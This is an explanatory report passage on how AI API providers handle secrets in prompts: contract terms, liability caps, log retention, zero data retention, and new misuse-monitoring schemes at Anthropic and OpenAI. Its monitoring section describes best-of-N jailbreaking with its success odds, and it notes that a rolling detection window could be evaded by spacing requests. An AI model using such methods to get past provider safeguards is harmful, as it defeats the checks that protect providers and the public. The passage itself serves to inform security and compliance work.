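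The plainest ban is in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which prohibits users of unpaid services from submitting "sensitive, confidential, or personal information". Google uses these users' prompts to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them after Google disconnects them from the user's account, API key and cloud project. Disconnecting them does little to protect the secrets in a `.env` file, which often contains both the database's password and its address.

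Google does not use paying customers' prompts to improve its products, and it logs them for a limited period, only to detect prohibited use and make legally required disclosures. Once a customer activates a billing account, these data terms also cover its free quota. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the same data terms without paying. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary by a company that tracks such documents, indicates that the terms still differed between paid and unpaid use in 2026.

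Which contract applies can depend on how a developer logs in. In 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, could read the same files however the developer logged in, but the terms differed. Google's general terms of service covered developers who signed in with a personal Google account, and the Gemini API terms for paid or unpaid services covered those who used an API key.

| Terms | Treatment of a secret in a prompt | Limit on the provider's liability |
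|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, services agreement | Confidential | Twelve months' fees, which can include indirect losses if OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality duties |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Confidential | Twelve months' fees, without indirect losses |
| Google, Gemini API, paid | Google limits its own use of prompts, but the additional terms have no confidentiality clause for them | Depends on Google's general API terms |
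| Google, Gemini API, unpaid | Customer must not send it; Google may use it and reviewers may read it | Depends on Google's general API terms |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon limits its own access to and use of customer content | Twelve months' fees for the service concerned |

### Deletion when the contract ends

OpenAI must delete customer content within thirty days after its agreement with the customer ends, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. It may also keep "Abusive Customer Content", which includes inputs that violate its restrictions, such as the ban on violating other people's rights. A client's password that a contractor sent without permission could arguably qualify, in which case OpenAI could keep it even though the client would want it deleted. "Deciding what to log and how long to keep it" covers normal retention periods.

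Anthropic must promptly destroy confidential information on request, except for copies that the law requires it to keep and copies in automatic backups. The customer can make this request while the contract is still in force, so a company can ask on the day it finds the `.env` file in a transcript, though the company should rotate the credentials first.

Anthropic's confidentiality duty survives the end of the agreement. OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 did not list confidentiality among the surviving clauses, but its variant for US government customers, approved in April 2026, does. A customer leaving OpenAI should check its own version, as well as its order form and OpenAI's *Service Terms*, which both override the main agreement in a conflict.

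### Who pays if the provider leaks a key

Suppose the company has paid its provider $6,000 over the past year. A thief copies the cloud key from the provider's log and runs up $90,000 of computing on the company's account. The thief also copies a client's records, and the client claims $200,000.

Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side is normally liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, but OpenAI can be if it breaks its confidentiality duty or security commitment. A separate clause caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap has exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct but not for leaks, so the company could claim the full $290,000 and collect at most $6,000. Anthropic's agreement has the same cap and excludes indirect losses even after a leak. The difference matters little to this company but could be worth millions to a customer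 that spends millions. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI's agreement dated January 1, 2026 keeps the cap.

If the client sued the provider, the company might even have to pay for the provider's defence under an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. The customer's indemnity covers outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs, and the cap does not limit it. Anthropic's customers owe nothing to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law. OpenAI's standard indemnity clause lacks that exception, but its government variant omits the customer's indemnity. Both providers also indemnify customers, but against intellectual property claims, so neither would pay the client's $200,000.

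There is a reasonable argument that the customer should bear the loss. The customer kept a long-lived key in a plain text file, let an agent read the folder, and could have limited what the key opened. The provider did not ask for the key and cannot tell what it protects, since similar keys might give access to a hobby project or a bank. If providers insured every customer against the worst case, they would have to include that in their prices, and careful customers would help cover the losses of careless ones.

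On the other side, only the provider decides who can read its logs and how to secure them, and customers cannot check either. Providers can also foresee accidents, and OpenAI anticipates in its own addendum that users may include sensitive data "unexpectedly in unstructured data". Neither agreement removes confidentiality from text that the customer should have withheld. A liability cap tied to fees also gives the provider the least reason to protect its smallest customers, whose keys can be as valuable as those of larger ones.

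The case for holding the provider responsible is stronger if its own carelessness caused the leak, and weaker for losses that occurred after the customer was warned. Contract law partly reflects this, because a customer generally cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, for instance by rotating the key once it knew of the leak. In California, a customer's carelessness in sending the key would not normally reduce contract damages, while Irish law, which governs Anthropic's agreements with European customers, lets a court reduce them for shared fault. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2025, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw*, that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but that would help customers only in extreme cases.

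Under the standard terms, the customer therefore bears nearly all of the loss. Large buyers often negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches. A buyer that expects its agents to handle credentials should ask for that cap to cover all customer content, not only personal data. Both providers send most disputes to private arbitration, so the public may never learn how arbitrators rule on leaked keys.

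### Where promises stop along the chain

Many people reach a model through an application, and the application may reach it through a cloud company or a router. Each contract normally binds only the two parties that made it. OpenAI's agreement expressly gives outsiders no right to enforce it. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not cover people who use another company's app built on Claude, because that company is the data controller. A person who types a password into such an app has to complain to the app's maker.

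BRYTER's *Addendum Claude*, for example, adds Anthropic as a subprocessor and promises customers that Anthropic will process their data only to run the model. BRYTER sells workflow software to legal and compliance teams and reaches Anthropic's models through Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Covered Models wherever it offers them. If BRYTER chose one of those models without a special arrangement, Anthropic could therefore keep the prompts without breaking its own terms. The customer could then claim only against BRYTER, which made the promise.

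The division of obligations also depends on which company sells the model. For Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, where the cloud company is the processor, Anthropic refers customers to that company for retention controls. Even the data that Anthropic requires sellers to retain for Covered Models stays in the cloud company's environment. But Anthropic has also asked Bedrock customers to accept a separate agreement with it, and asked the same of customers on Google's cloud in its terms (Anthropic, 2024). A customer can therefore have a contract with Anthropic while Amazon holds the log, and a zero data retention arrangement with Anthropic does not bind Amazon.

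If requests reach the provider through a router's account, the router is the provider's customer. The provider owes confidentiality to the router and applies the router's retention settings, so a company's own zero data retention arrangement doesn't cover requests that a developer's agent sends through such a service. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, and OpenAI forbids customers to resell access to their accounts. Some of the marketplace sellers that Moore's team traced may therefore have had no right to pass requests on. A company whose prompt went through one of them has no contract with the seller or, for that request, with the provider.

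Prompts sent to a host of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pass through fewer companies because the model's maker never receives them. The customer may still have to accept the maker's conditions. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, for instance, make access subject to separate "Third-Party Model Terms". Such conditions usually restrict how people use the model, so the customer has to rely on the host's own contract for confidentiality. The section "Responding when stored prompts are stolen" covers the breach involving the application maker Notion and the host Fireworks AI.

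An agent can also send a secret to a third party by calling an outside tool, such as a server that connects it to a project tracker. The text in that call falls under the tool operator's policies. OpenAI warns of this in its documentation, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for third-party features. The developer may have connected the tool without reading its terms.

The GDPR fills some of the gaps in the chain of contracts. Article 28 requires a processor to impose the same data protection obligations on its subprocessors, and the EU's standard clauses for data transfers abroad let the people whose data is involved enforce many of the terms. Maria Keller could use those rights for the password attached to the `maria.keller` account, but nobody has them for the machine key.

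### Whether a prompt can cost a company its trade secret

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, but only if its owner tries to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires "reasonable measures", and a 2016 EU directive requires reasonable steps under the circumstances. This requirement matters more for formulas, source code and customer lists than for passwords, whose status as trade secrets is disputed.

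Whether a secret stays protected after a company sends it to a supplier depends on whether the supplier has a duty to keep it confidential. This is why companies can use outside engineers and cloud storage without losing protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that an owner loses the property right by disclosing a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. A company that sends source code under OpenAI's or Anthropic's business terms can point to an express duty of confidentiality. A company that pastes the code into Google's unpaid service outside Europe does so despite an instruction not to, and agrees that reviewers may read it. Google's paid terms restrict what Google does with prompts, but a court would have to decide whether that amounts to a duty to keep them secret.

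In *Smash Franchise Partners v. Kanda Holdings* (2020), a Delaware judge found that a company had not taken reasonable steps to protect information it presented in Zoom calls, because it had reused one meeting code, set no password and not screened the participants. A company that lets staff send secrets through any chatbot or router they like could face the same criticism, even if its main provider offers good contract terms.

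Two decisions from February 2026 concern chatbots directly, but they are about legal privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy gave users no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's ChatGPT material under the work-product rule, which a litigant loses mainly by disclosing material to an opponent. Trade-secret law is closer to *Heppner*, since protection also depends partly on whether the recipient had to keep the information confidential. But the reasoning in *Heppner* is much weaker where business terms make every prompt confidential.

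An owner who later has to prove it took reasonable measures to protect a secret will need records of which terms applied to each tool on the date of disclosure and what staff could send to it. If the secret belongs to a client, the company also needs the client's permission to disclose it to suppliers, even if its contract with the provider includes a confidentiality clause.

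## Deciding what to log and how long to keep it

The law and the standard contracts leave most of this decision to the provider. For each request, a provider can store nothing, only data about the request, the text with sensitive parts removed, or the full text, and it can choose differently for each log or database. If the developer's agent sends a `.env` file, the provider may keep the whole file in an abuse-monitoring log for 30 days, but keep only a count of its tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) in a billing table for years.

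### What speaks for each choice

Storing nothing is best for the owner of a secret such as a database password, because an attacker who breaches the logs won't find it and nobody has to delete it later. But a provider that stores nothing cannot bill correctly or explain why a request failed, so a policy of storing nothing usually means storing only metadata.

**Metadata** includes the account, the time, the model, the number of tokens and any error code. That is enough to settle a billing dispute, because a customer contesting the charge for 40 requests needs their times and sizes, not their contents. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the company still records token counts and response times for OpenAI models when a customer has zero data retention.

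Metadata can still contain text that the customer wrote, such as a schema, which is a template that fixes the form of the model's answer. OpenAI classes these schemas as system data, which its regional storage commitments do not cover. Anthropic caches them for up to 24 hours after their last use, even under ZDR, and tells health care customers to keep patient data out of them. A developer who writes a real key into a schema as a sample value has stored it where few people would think to look.

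**Redacted text** lets an engineer see what went wrong without seeing the password. Microsoft does something similar with the audit logs of its online services. A scrubbing program replaces customer data fields with a hash before uploading the log, and Microsoft keeps most of the scrubbed data for 90 or 180 days, depending on the system. Prompts are harder to redact because, unlike audit records, they have no named fields. The program has to recognise a password in running text, and anything it misses stays in the log. "Choosing whether to refuse, redact, warn or do nothing" covers redaction.

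Abuse detection is the best reason to keep the full text of prompts. Someone can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, and an investigator who hears about it two weeks later can reconstruct the session only if the text still exists. Engineers also need the exact input to reproduce some faults, and features such as overnight batches have to store the text to work.

Not all of these purposes require logging every request or keeping logs for a month. Microsoft automatically checks prompts for its Azure models as they arrive and stores a sample for human review only when it sees signs of abuse. Approved customers can have this storage turned off, but the automatic checks continue. If those checks then find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept storage and review again. The weakness of this approach is that the provider has no record of any abuse the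 automatic checks miss.

Retention periods for debugging can vary widely within a single company. When a customer lets a Gemini model consult Google Search, Google Cloud keeps queries and context for up to three days, partly to debug the system. When the model consults Google Maps, Google Cloud keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. The two services may differ in ways that outsiders can't see, but a regulator could reasonably ask why Google keeps the Maps data ten times as long.

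### Current defaults

The main providers' standard periods range from nothing to 90 days, and they apply to different amounts of text.

| Service | What the provider stores by default | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses, in the abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Deleted within 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
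| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Flagged prompts of customers on the online terms | Up to 90 days |
| AWS, models on Amazon Bedrock that permit zero retention | Nothing | None |
| AWS, most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI models | A sample of prompts and responses when it detects signs of abuse | No period in its main data policy |

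OpenAI keeps a 30-day abuse log by default. Its Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces for sending prompts, also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer sets the `store` option to false. OpenAI may keep the abuse log longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a retention period of 30 days for API inputs and outputs, as does a second copy on Anthropic's support site. Some websites give seven days instead. For example, BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?* reports a cut from 30 days to 7 on September 14, 2025. Anthropic may have used the shorter period for a while, since the reported date is so specific.

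Anthropic's developer documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for its Covered Models. This is compatible with the 30-day retention period if 30 days is the maximum and most text is deleted sooner, but Anthropic does not explain this. Customers should plan for 30 days. For flagged chats, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

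The 55 days come from Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API for developers. Google also keeps separate logs that developers can browse, described in its *Data logging and sharing*. These are on by default for calls to its Interactions API and, in projects created since October 26, 2026, for ordinary calls that generate text. They also last 55 days, but the project's owner can shorten this to 28, 14 or 7 days or switch the logs off. If a developer with a new paid project leaves the settings unchanged, Google therefore keeps two copies of the `.env` file for 55 days.

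Customers who buy Gemini through Google Cloud have different terms. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that the company may log prompts when a classifier detects suspicious activity. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

According to *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, customers can choose a retention mode, including `none`, for each region or project. If a model permits `none`, as Claude Opus 4.8 does, Amazon stores nothing whichever mode the customer has chosen, apart from the exceptions listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon thus sells capable models without a standing log of their traffic, which weakens any claim that a provider must keep every prompt. This does not show that a log would be useless, because Amazon has not published how much abuse it misses.

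Microsoft's retention period for Azure is hard to establish. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that Microsoft had removed a statement that it stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. A Microsoft employee replied that the 30-day limit still applied. A forum answer from February 2025 is weak evidence for a compliance file, so a customer that needs a definite period should get written confirmation from Microsoft.

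### How many secrets a log holds

Suppose a provider answers 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them contain a working credential. That rate is an assumption, taken from the lower of the two rates measured per session. The provider would then receive 1,000 requests with working credentials every day. If it logged the full text for 30 days, the log would hold 30,000 of these requests at any time, compared with 7,000 if it kept the text for 7 days.

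Flagged requests add to this total. If classifiers flag one in 1,000 of the requests with secrets, and the provider keeps those for two years, the long-term store grows by one record a day until it levels off at about 730 (some 30 of which are also in the ordinary log). The size of the store depends heavily on the flagging rate. Classifiers probably flag requests with credentials more often than others, because security testers handle many credentials and also send port scans and exploit code. At one in 100, the long-term store would hold 7,300 records, more than the whole seven-day log.

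What a provider logs can matter more than how long it keeps the logs. At the original flagging rate, a provider that logged only flagged requests and kept them for 90 days would hold 90 records with secrets, compared with 30,000 for one that logged every request and kept them for a month. However, employees are most likely to read those 90 records.

The number of records overstates the number of secrets because agents resend their history. If every session looked like the `.env` example, with 37 requests carrying the same two credentials, the 30,000 records would come from only about 800 sessions. Deleting 36 of the 37 copies would still not protect the owners, because a thief needs only one copy of each credential.

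A short retention period also protects less against an intruder who stays than against one who copies the log once and leaves. A single copy contains 30,000 records with secrets if the log covers 30 days, and 7,000 if it covers seven. If the intruder then collects new requests for another month, the totals rise to 60,000 and 37,000. GitGuardian's finding that some credentials still work after several years suggests that old records can still be harmful.

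### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise about storage. Anthropic's version covers only data "at rest", meaning on disk or similar lasting media, so it would not stop an intruder like the one at NEAR AI from reading requests in a server's memory.

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have to apply for zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic switches it on for one organisation at a time, so a company that opens a second account for a new team has to ask again. OpenAI offers both ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse log but doesn't change features that store data. ZDR also keeps content out of the log, and it treats `store` as false in every request, even if the developer has set it to true. Customers with either control become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also requires approval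 for such controls before customers can store data in any region outside the United States.

Both companies exclude certain features and content from the arrangement. Google Cloud customers can get zero retention by changing several settings, but some Google Cloud services always store data.

| Data that remains despite ZDR | How long |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: batches | 29 days |
| Anthropic: data in code-execution containers | Up to 30 days |
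| Anthropic: uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry date |
| Anthropic: transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic: flagged sessions | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI: files and batches | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI: images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review; no period given |
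| Google Cloud: queries and context sent to Google Search | Up to 3 days |
| Google Cloud: prompts and outputs that use Google Maps | 30 days |

According to another of Anthropic's support articles, the company keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ZDR. Providers may also keep data that the law requires them to keep, which "Handling court orders and government demands for stored prompts" covers. "Monitoring for misuse and limiting who may read prompts" covers the mandatory retention for Anthropic's Covered Models.

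The exceptions are easy to trigger by accident. The latest versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools filter results by running code, which ZDR does not cover. A developer who upgrades either tool therefore loses ZDR for that data unless they set an option that turns the filtering off. The API usually accepts such a request, though it would return an error if the organisation had Anthropic's health-data configuration instead. ZDR also does not cover Anthropic's web console, so an engineer who pastes a failing prompt there to investigate it loses ZDR for that prompt.

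Amazon is stricter. If a customer sets Bedrock's retention mode to `none` and then calls a model that requires retention, Amazon blocks the request. An administrator can also forbid every other mode across the company. But the setting applies to one region at a time, and unconfigured regions use each model's default.

Some developers mistake `store=false` for zero data retention (ZDR). Google Cloud warns that the option does not enable ZDR for the OpenAI models it sells, and that ZDR approval for OpenAI's own API does not carry over to them. On Bedrock, Amazon keeps data from some models for safety review even when `store` is false. The customer cannot retrieve the response, but Amazon still has it, so a failed retrieval does not prove deletion.

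Customers cannot always find out whether they qualify for zero data retention (ZDR). In *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a company with a paid production service asked whether it could have ZDR or would have to move to Google's cloud platform. Another company replied that it had signed up for the paid tier because it understood that ZDR was available there. Once a provider approves the arrangement, customers can usually check the setting. For example, Microsoft adds the attribute `ContentLogging` with the value `false` to an Azure resource only when storage for abuse monitoring is off.

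### Why a prompt cache is not a log

Because a log exists so that someone can look things up later, it holds readable text, sorted by account and time, on disks that the provider backs up. A cache, which the provider can lose without harm, mostly holds tensors on the machine that will reuse them, with no tool for finding every prompt that contains a password. To steal a prompt from the cache, a thief would need access to the right machine within a short time and would then have to reconstruct the text from the tensors, which is possible in principle for someone who has the model.

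The cache's short lifetime matters as much as its format. Microsoft usually clears Azure's in-memory cache after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. The `.env` lines stay cached while an agent keeps sending requests, but they disappear within an hour of the end of the session, or immediately if the machine loses power. Anthropic also holds its cache in memory and deletes it promptly after it expires, so it allows caching under ZDR.

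The distinction is weaker when the cache spills onto disk. When memory is full, Microsoft's extended cache moves tensors to storage attached to the model's processors for up to 24 hours. OpenAI does the same and counts this as compatible with ZDR. It rejects requests for memory-only caching on GPT-5.5. OpenAI also lets customers pay more for a minimum lifetime of 12 hours instead of 30 minutes, which suits fixed instructions better than a conversation that might contain a key. On some models, Google Cloud writes tensors to encrypted durable storage by default when memory runs out. Customers that forbid storage at rest can turn this off per project and keep the in-memory cache.

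Keeping data only in memory does not by itself make a feature eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic offers message threads, which spare an agent from resending the conversation. It holds a thread's contents in encrypted memory, never writes them to lasting storage and deletes them within an hour of the last use, but it still lists threads as ineligible for ZDR. Unlike the prompt cache, a thread keeps the conversation itself between requests, which ZDR customers have asked the provider not to do.

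### What a purge must reach

A purge removes every copy of a record whose retention period has ended. Deleting the entry in the main log is easy, but the provider also has to delete copies in the log's replicas and search indexes, review queues, samples that engineers took for testing, and backups. Together AI's stolen samples were in a repository at another company, where an internal log's expiry date would have had no effect.

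Some copies have much longer retention periods. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years, so a developer who presses the thumbs-down button after a bad answer may cause the `.env` file to be kept for that long instead of 30 days. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies records of their own staff's activity, including transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines. These transcripts are kept for six years by default, though the API does not capture local sessions under ZDR. In the Gemini API, a developer can copy logs into a dataset, which has no set retention period and remains after the logs are purged.

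Providers need to decide how long to keep each type of data derived from a prompt. If the prompt contains a password, a classifier score of 0.8 reveals nothing about the password and can reasonably be kept after the prompt is deleted. A reviewer's note or an automatic summary may quote the password and should be deleted with the prompt. A hash of the password is less revealing than a quotation but riskier than a score, because anyone who has the hash of a short password can test guesses against it until one matches.

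Deletion also takes time. Google marks its developer logs for deletion at the end of the retention period, but this may not erase them immediately. When an enterprise customer shortens its retention period, Anthropic removes the older data in a daily background process that can take several days. OpenAI removes objects from its older Assistants interface 30 days after the customer deletes them.

Backups extend retention further. Suppose the database password enters a 30-day log on day 0, the deletion job runs three days late, and the provider makes a backup every night and keeps it for 35 days. The last backup containing the password is made on the night of day 32 and expires on day 67. A provider that advertises 30-day retention should state whether that includes backups.

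A provider can encrypt each day's log with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the backups. Any text that somebody decrypted and exported before then stays readable. Customers generally cannot make abuse logs unreadable this way themselves. Google Cloud, for example, does not use customer-managed keys for its abuse-monitoring logs, so those logs stay readable after a customer destroys its key.

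Failed deletion usually goes unnoticed because nobody complains when a job skips a table. The simplest check is the age of the oldest record in each store. If a log with a 30-day limit contains a 50-day-old entry, either the deletion job has failed or someone has made an exception, which needs a reason and an end date. Engineers can also write a marked test record into the log and, after the retention period ends, search every store for it, including a backup restored for the test. A log that keeps growing while traffic stays level is another warning sign.

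Restoring a backup can bring back deleted records. If a provider recovers from an outage with a copy made ten days earlier, that copy may contain records deleted since then, including any that a customer asked the provider to remove. The provider therefore needs to keep a list of deletions outside the backed-up system and repeat those deletions before it puts the restored copy into use.

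## Monitoring for misuse and limiting who may read prompts

Providers store prompts mainly to catch people who misuse their models. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were long exempt, because the provider ran automatic classifiers on each request as it arrived and then discarded the text. In June 2026 Anthropic decided this was not enough for its strongest models. The resulting dispute with its customers and with OpenAI led both companies to design monitoring in which the customer can hold the stored prompts and no employee of the provider has to read them.

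### Misuse that no single request reveals

Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

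Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

To find such patterns, a provider has to keep some data, but not necessarily the text. A count of blocked requests per account would expose many best-of-N attacks. For Houze's example, the provider could label each conversation, such as "software vulnerability" or "remote access", and delete the words. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that the two companies disagree about how much raw content a provider needs in addition to the signals it derives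 from that content. Someone has to choose the labels in advance, so if investigators learn of a new method of attack three weeks later, they can search old text for it but usually not old labels. But the old text also contains the `.env` files of customers who did nothing wrong.

Stolen credentials are another reason Anthropic gives for monitoring. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. This seems to mean the keys that customers use to reach Claude, rather than keys inside prompts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. Monitoring also protects the customer, who pays for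 whatever the thief does. hrbrmstr's decoy keys showed that thieves want such access.

Much of the evidence that a Claude key has been stolen is metadata, such as a new country, unusual hours or a sudden rise in volume, and providers keep metadata even under zero data retention (ZDR). Stored text helps most against a thief who keeps the volume low and connects from a plausible address. Storing text also creates a new target, because the logs hold the cloud keys and database passwords of many customers. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the thefts that the company found through stored text and would have missed with metadata alone.

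### Anthropic's retention rule and OpenAI's answer

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as Covered Models, its term for models that pose a higher risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' retention of their prompts and responses on every platform that offers them. Consumer plans and ordinary API accounts did not change, because Anthropic already stored their text. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

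The rule is at least hard to trigger by accident. If an organisation without retention calls Fable 5, the API returns an error. After accepting the terms, an administrator can turn on retention for a single workspace (a part of the account with its own settings). ZDR is then unavailable in that workspace, including for older models. The company in the `.env` example could therefore allow Fable 5 in a workspace for public code and use another workspace for agents that can open production settings. On Microsoft Foundry, it would need a separate Azure subscription.

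*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. The rule also affected customers of Anthropic's customers. In July, Harvey's *Extended AI Features* told users of its legal software that Fable 5 was an optional feature that came without zero data retention (ZDR) and with human review. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, but called it essential.

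OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. On August 19, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the retained data themselves. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, though Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers that had chosen to take part.

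Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement, including in response to misuse. It also requires retention from everyone in its cyber verification programme, which security teams apply to join. The exception is internal use by customers who already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Security testers handle more credentials than most users, so this requirement affects an unusually sensitive group.

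Neither company had finished its rollout by early December. Anthropic listed EFS among its current arrangements for the API, but customers still had to apply and were not guaranteed access, according to *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. OpenAI had promised to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November it offered ZDR with PSP to approved customers and cited an appendix to the white paper in its documentation, so it appears to have kept the second promise as well.

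### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the company from the `.env` example uses Fable 5.2 under EFS with every option turned on. The agent's request reaches Anthropic as before, and the model reads the file as plain text in the server's memory. Anthropic's real-time classifiers also check the request. Anthropic then sends a record, which it calls Sealed Safety Data, to a storage account the company rents from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The company holds the encryption key, decides who may open the record, and keeps the log of who opened it.

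Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse. They look for people trying to build cyberattack tools or biological weapons, for example, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a credential. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has not disclosed how long the window is. With a seven-day window, an attacker who sent one suspicious request every eight days would never have two in the same window.

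When the systems detect a pattern, they send the flag to the company, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the prompts. Banks and law firms asked for this because rules restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents, and their own reviewers already have clearance. This is also the quickest way to handle a leaked credential, since the company that gets the flag is usually the one that can rotate the key. However, the company has to staff the alert queue and pay its cloud provider for the storage.

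Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that turns on only the storage has not ruled out human review at Anthropic. Some features also stop working. The batch service rejects new jobs, Anthropic-hosted agents do not run, and a customer-held key disables structured outputs (answers that follow a fixed template) on Covered Models. Code execution is a greater risk to secrets because it keeps working but stores its data with Anthropic, outside the arrangement.

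Anthropic's documentation also makes no exception for EFS from the two-year retention of flagged sessions. A customer who chose EFS so that Anthropic would hold nothing should ask Anthropic to confirm in writing whether that retention applies.

### How Private Safety Processing works

PSP resembles EFS until the software finds something. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each request, and PSP adds an automated comparison of related requests over time. One version, ZDR with PSP, keeps the prompts in storage that the customer controls. The other, Private Retention with PSP, keeps them in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers, and in the August preview the customer controls the keys. Private Retention may cover only flagged content and a sample of requests.

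If PSP detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Suppose a security team's agent runs a port scan in a session that also contains the company's cloud key. OpenAI might learn only that the account produced a severe cyber alert. If OpenAI suspends the account, the company can appeal and may choose to share the transcript to show that the work was legitimate. The company should remove the key from the transcript first, because OpenAI's reviewers would otherwise see the secret that PSP had kept from them.

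The largest difference between the designs is therefore who learns of a flag. Anthropic says that under EFS, flags go to the customer. This works well against a thief or a rogue employee but does little if the customer's own managers are misusing the model. Anthropic limits that danger by checking who is eligible. Under PSP, OpenAI can act without the customer's cooperation, but with little evidence. Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and have the customer hold the case. With EFS, Anthropic has since gone further, letting the customer hold both the case and the alert.

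Anthropic sends flags to the customer, which supports its position that it is only a processor. OpenAI uses alerts for enforcement, which makes it look more like a controller, though an alert's category and severity score contain little personal data.

OpenAI's commitment to ZDR is also weaker in its documentation than in its August announcement. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers and move them to Private Retention. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may also review flagged content despite ZDR, but only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

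| | Anthropic, standard terms for Covered Models | Anthropic, EFS with all options | OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts stay | Anthropic; the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, by default | Customer | Customer | Customer, according to the August preview |
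| What the software reads | Traffic from at least 30 days | A rolling window of undisclosed length | Related requests | Flagged content and a sample of requests |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | No prompts | Category and severity of an alert | Category and severity, unless the law requires more |
| Who investigates a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement |

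### What the customer still has to trust

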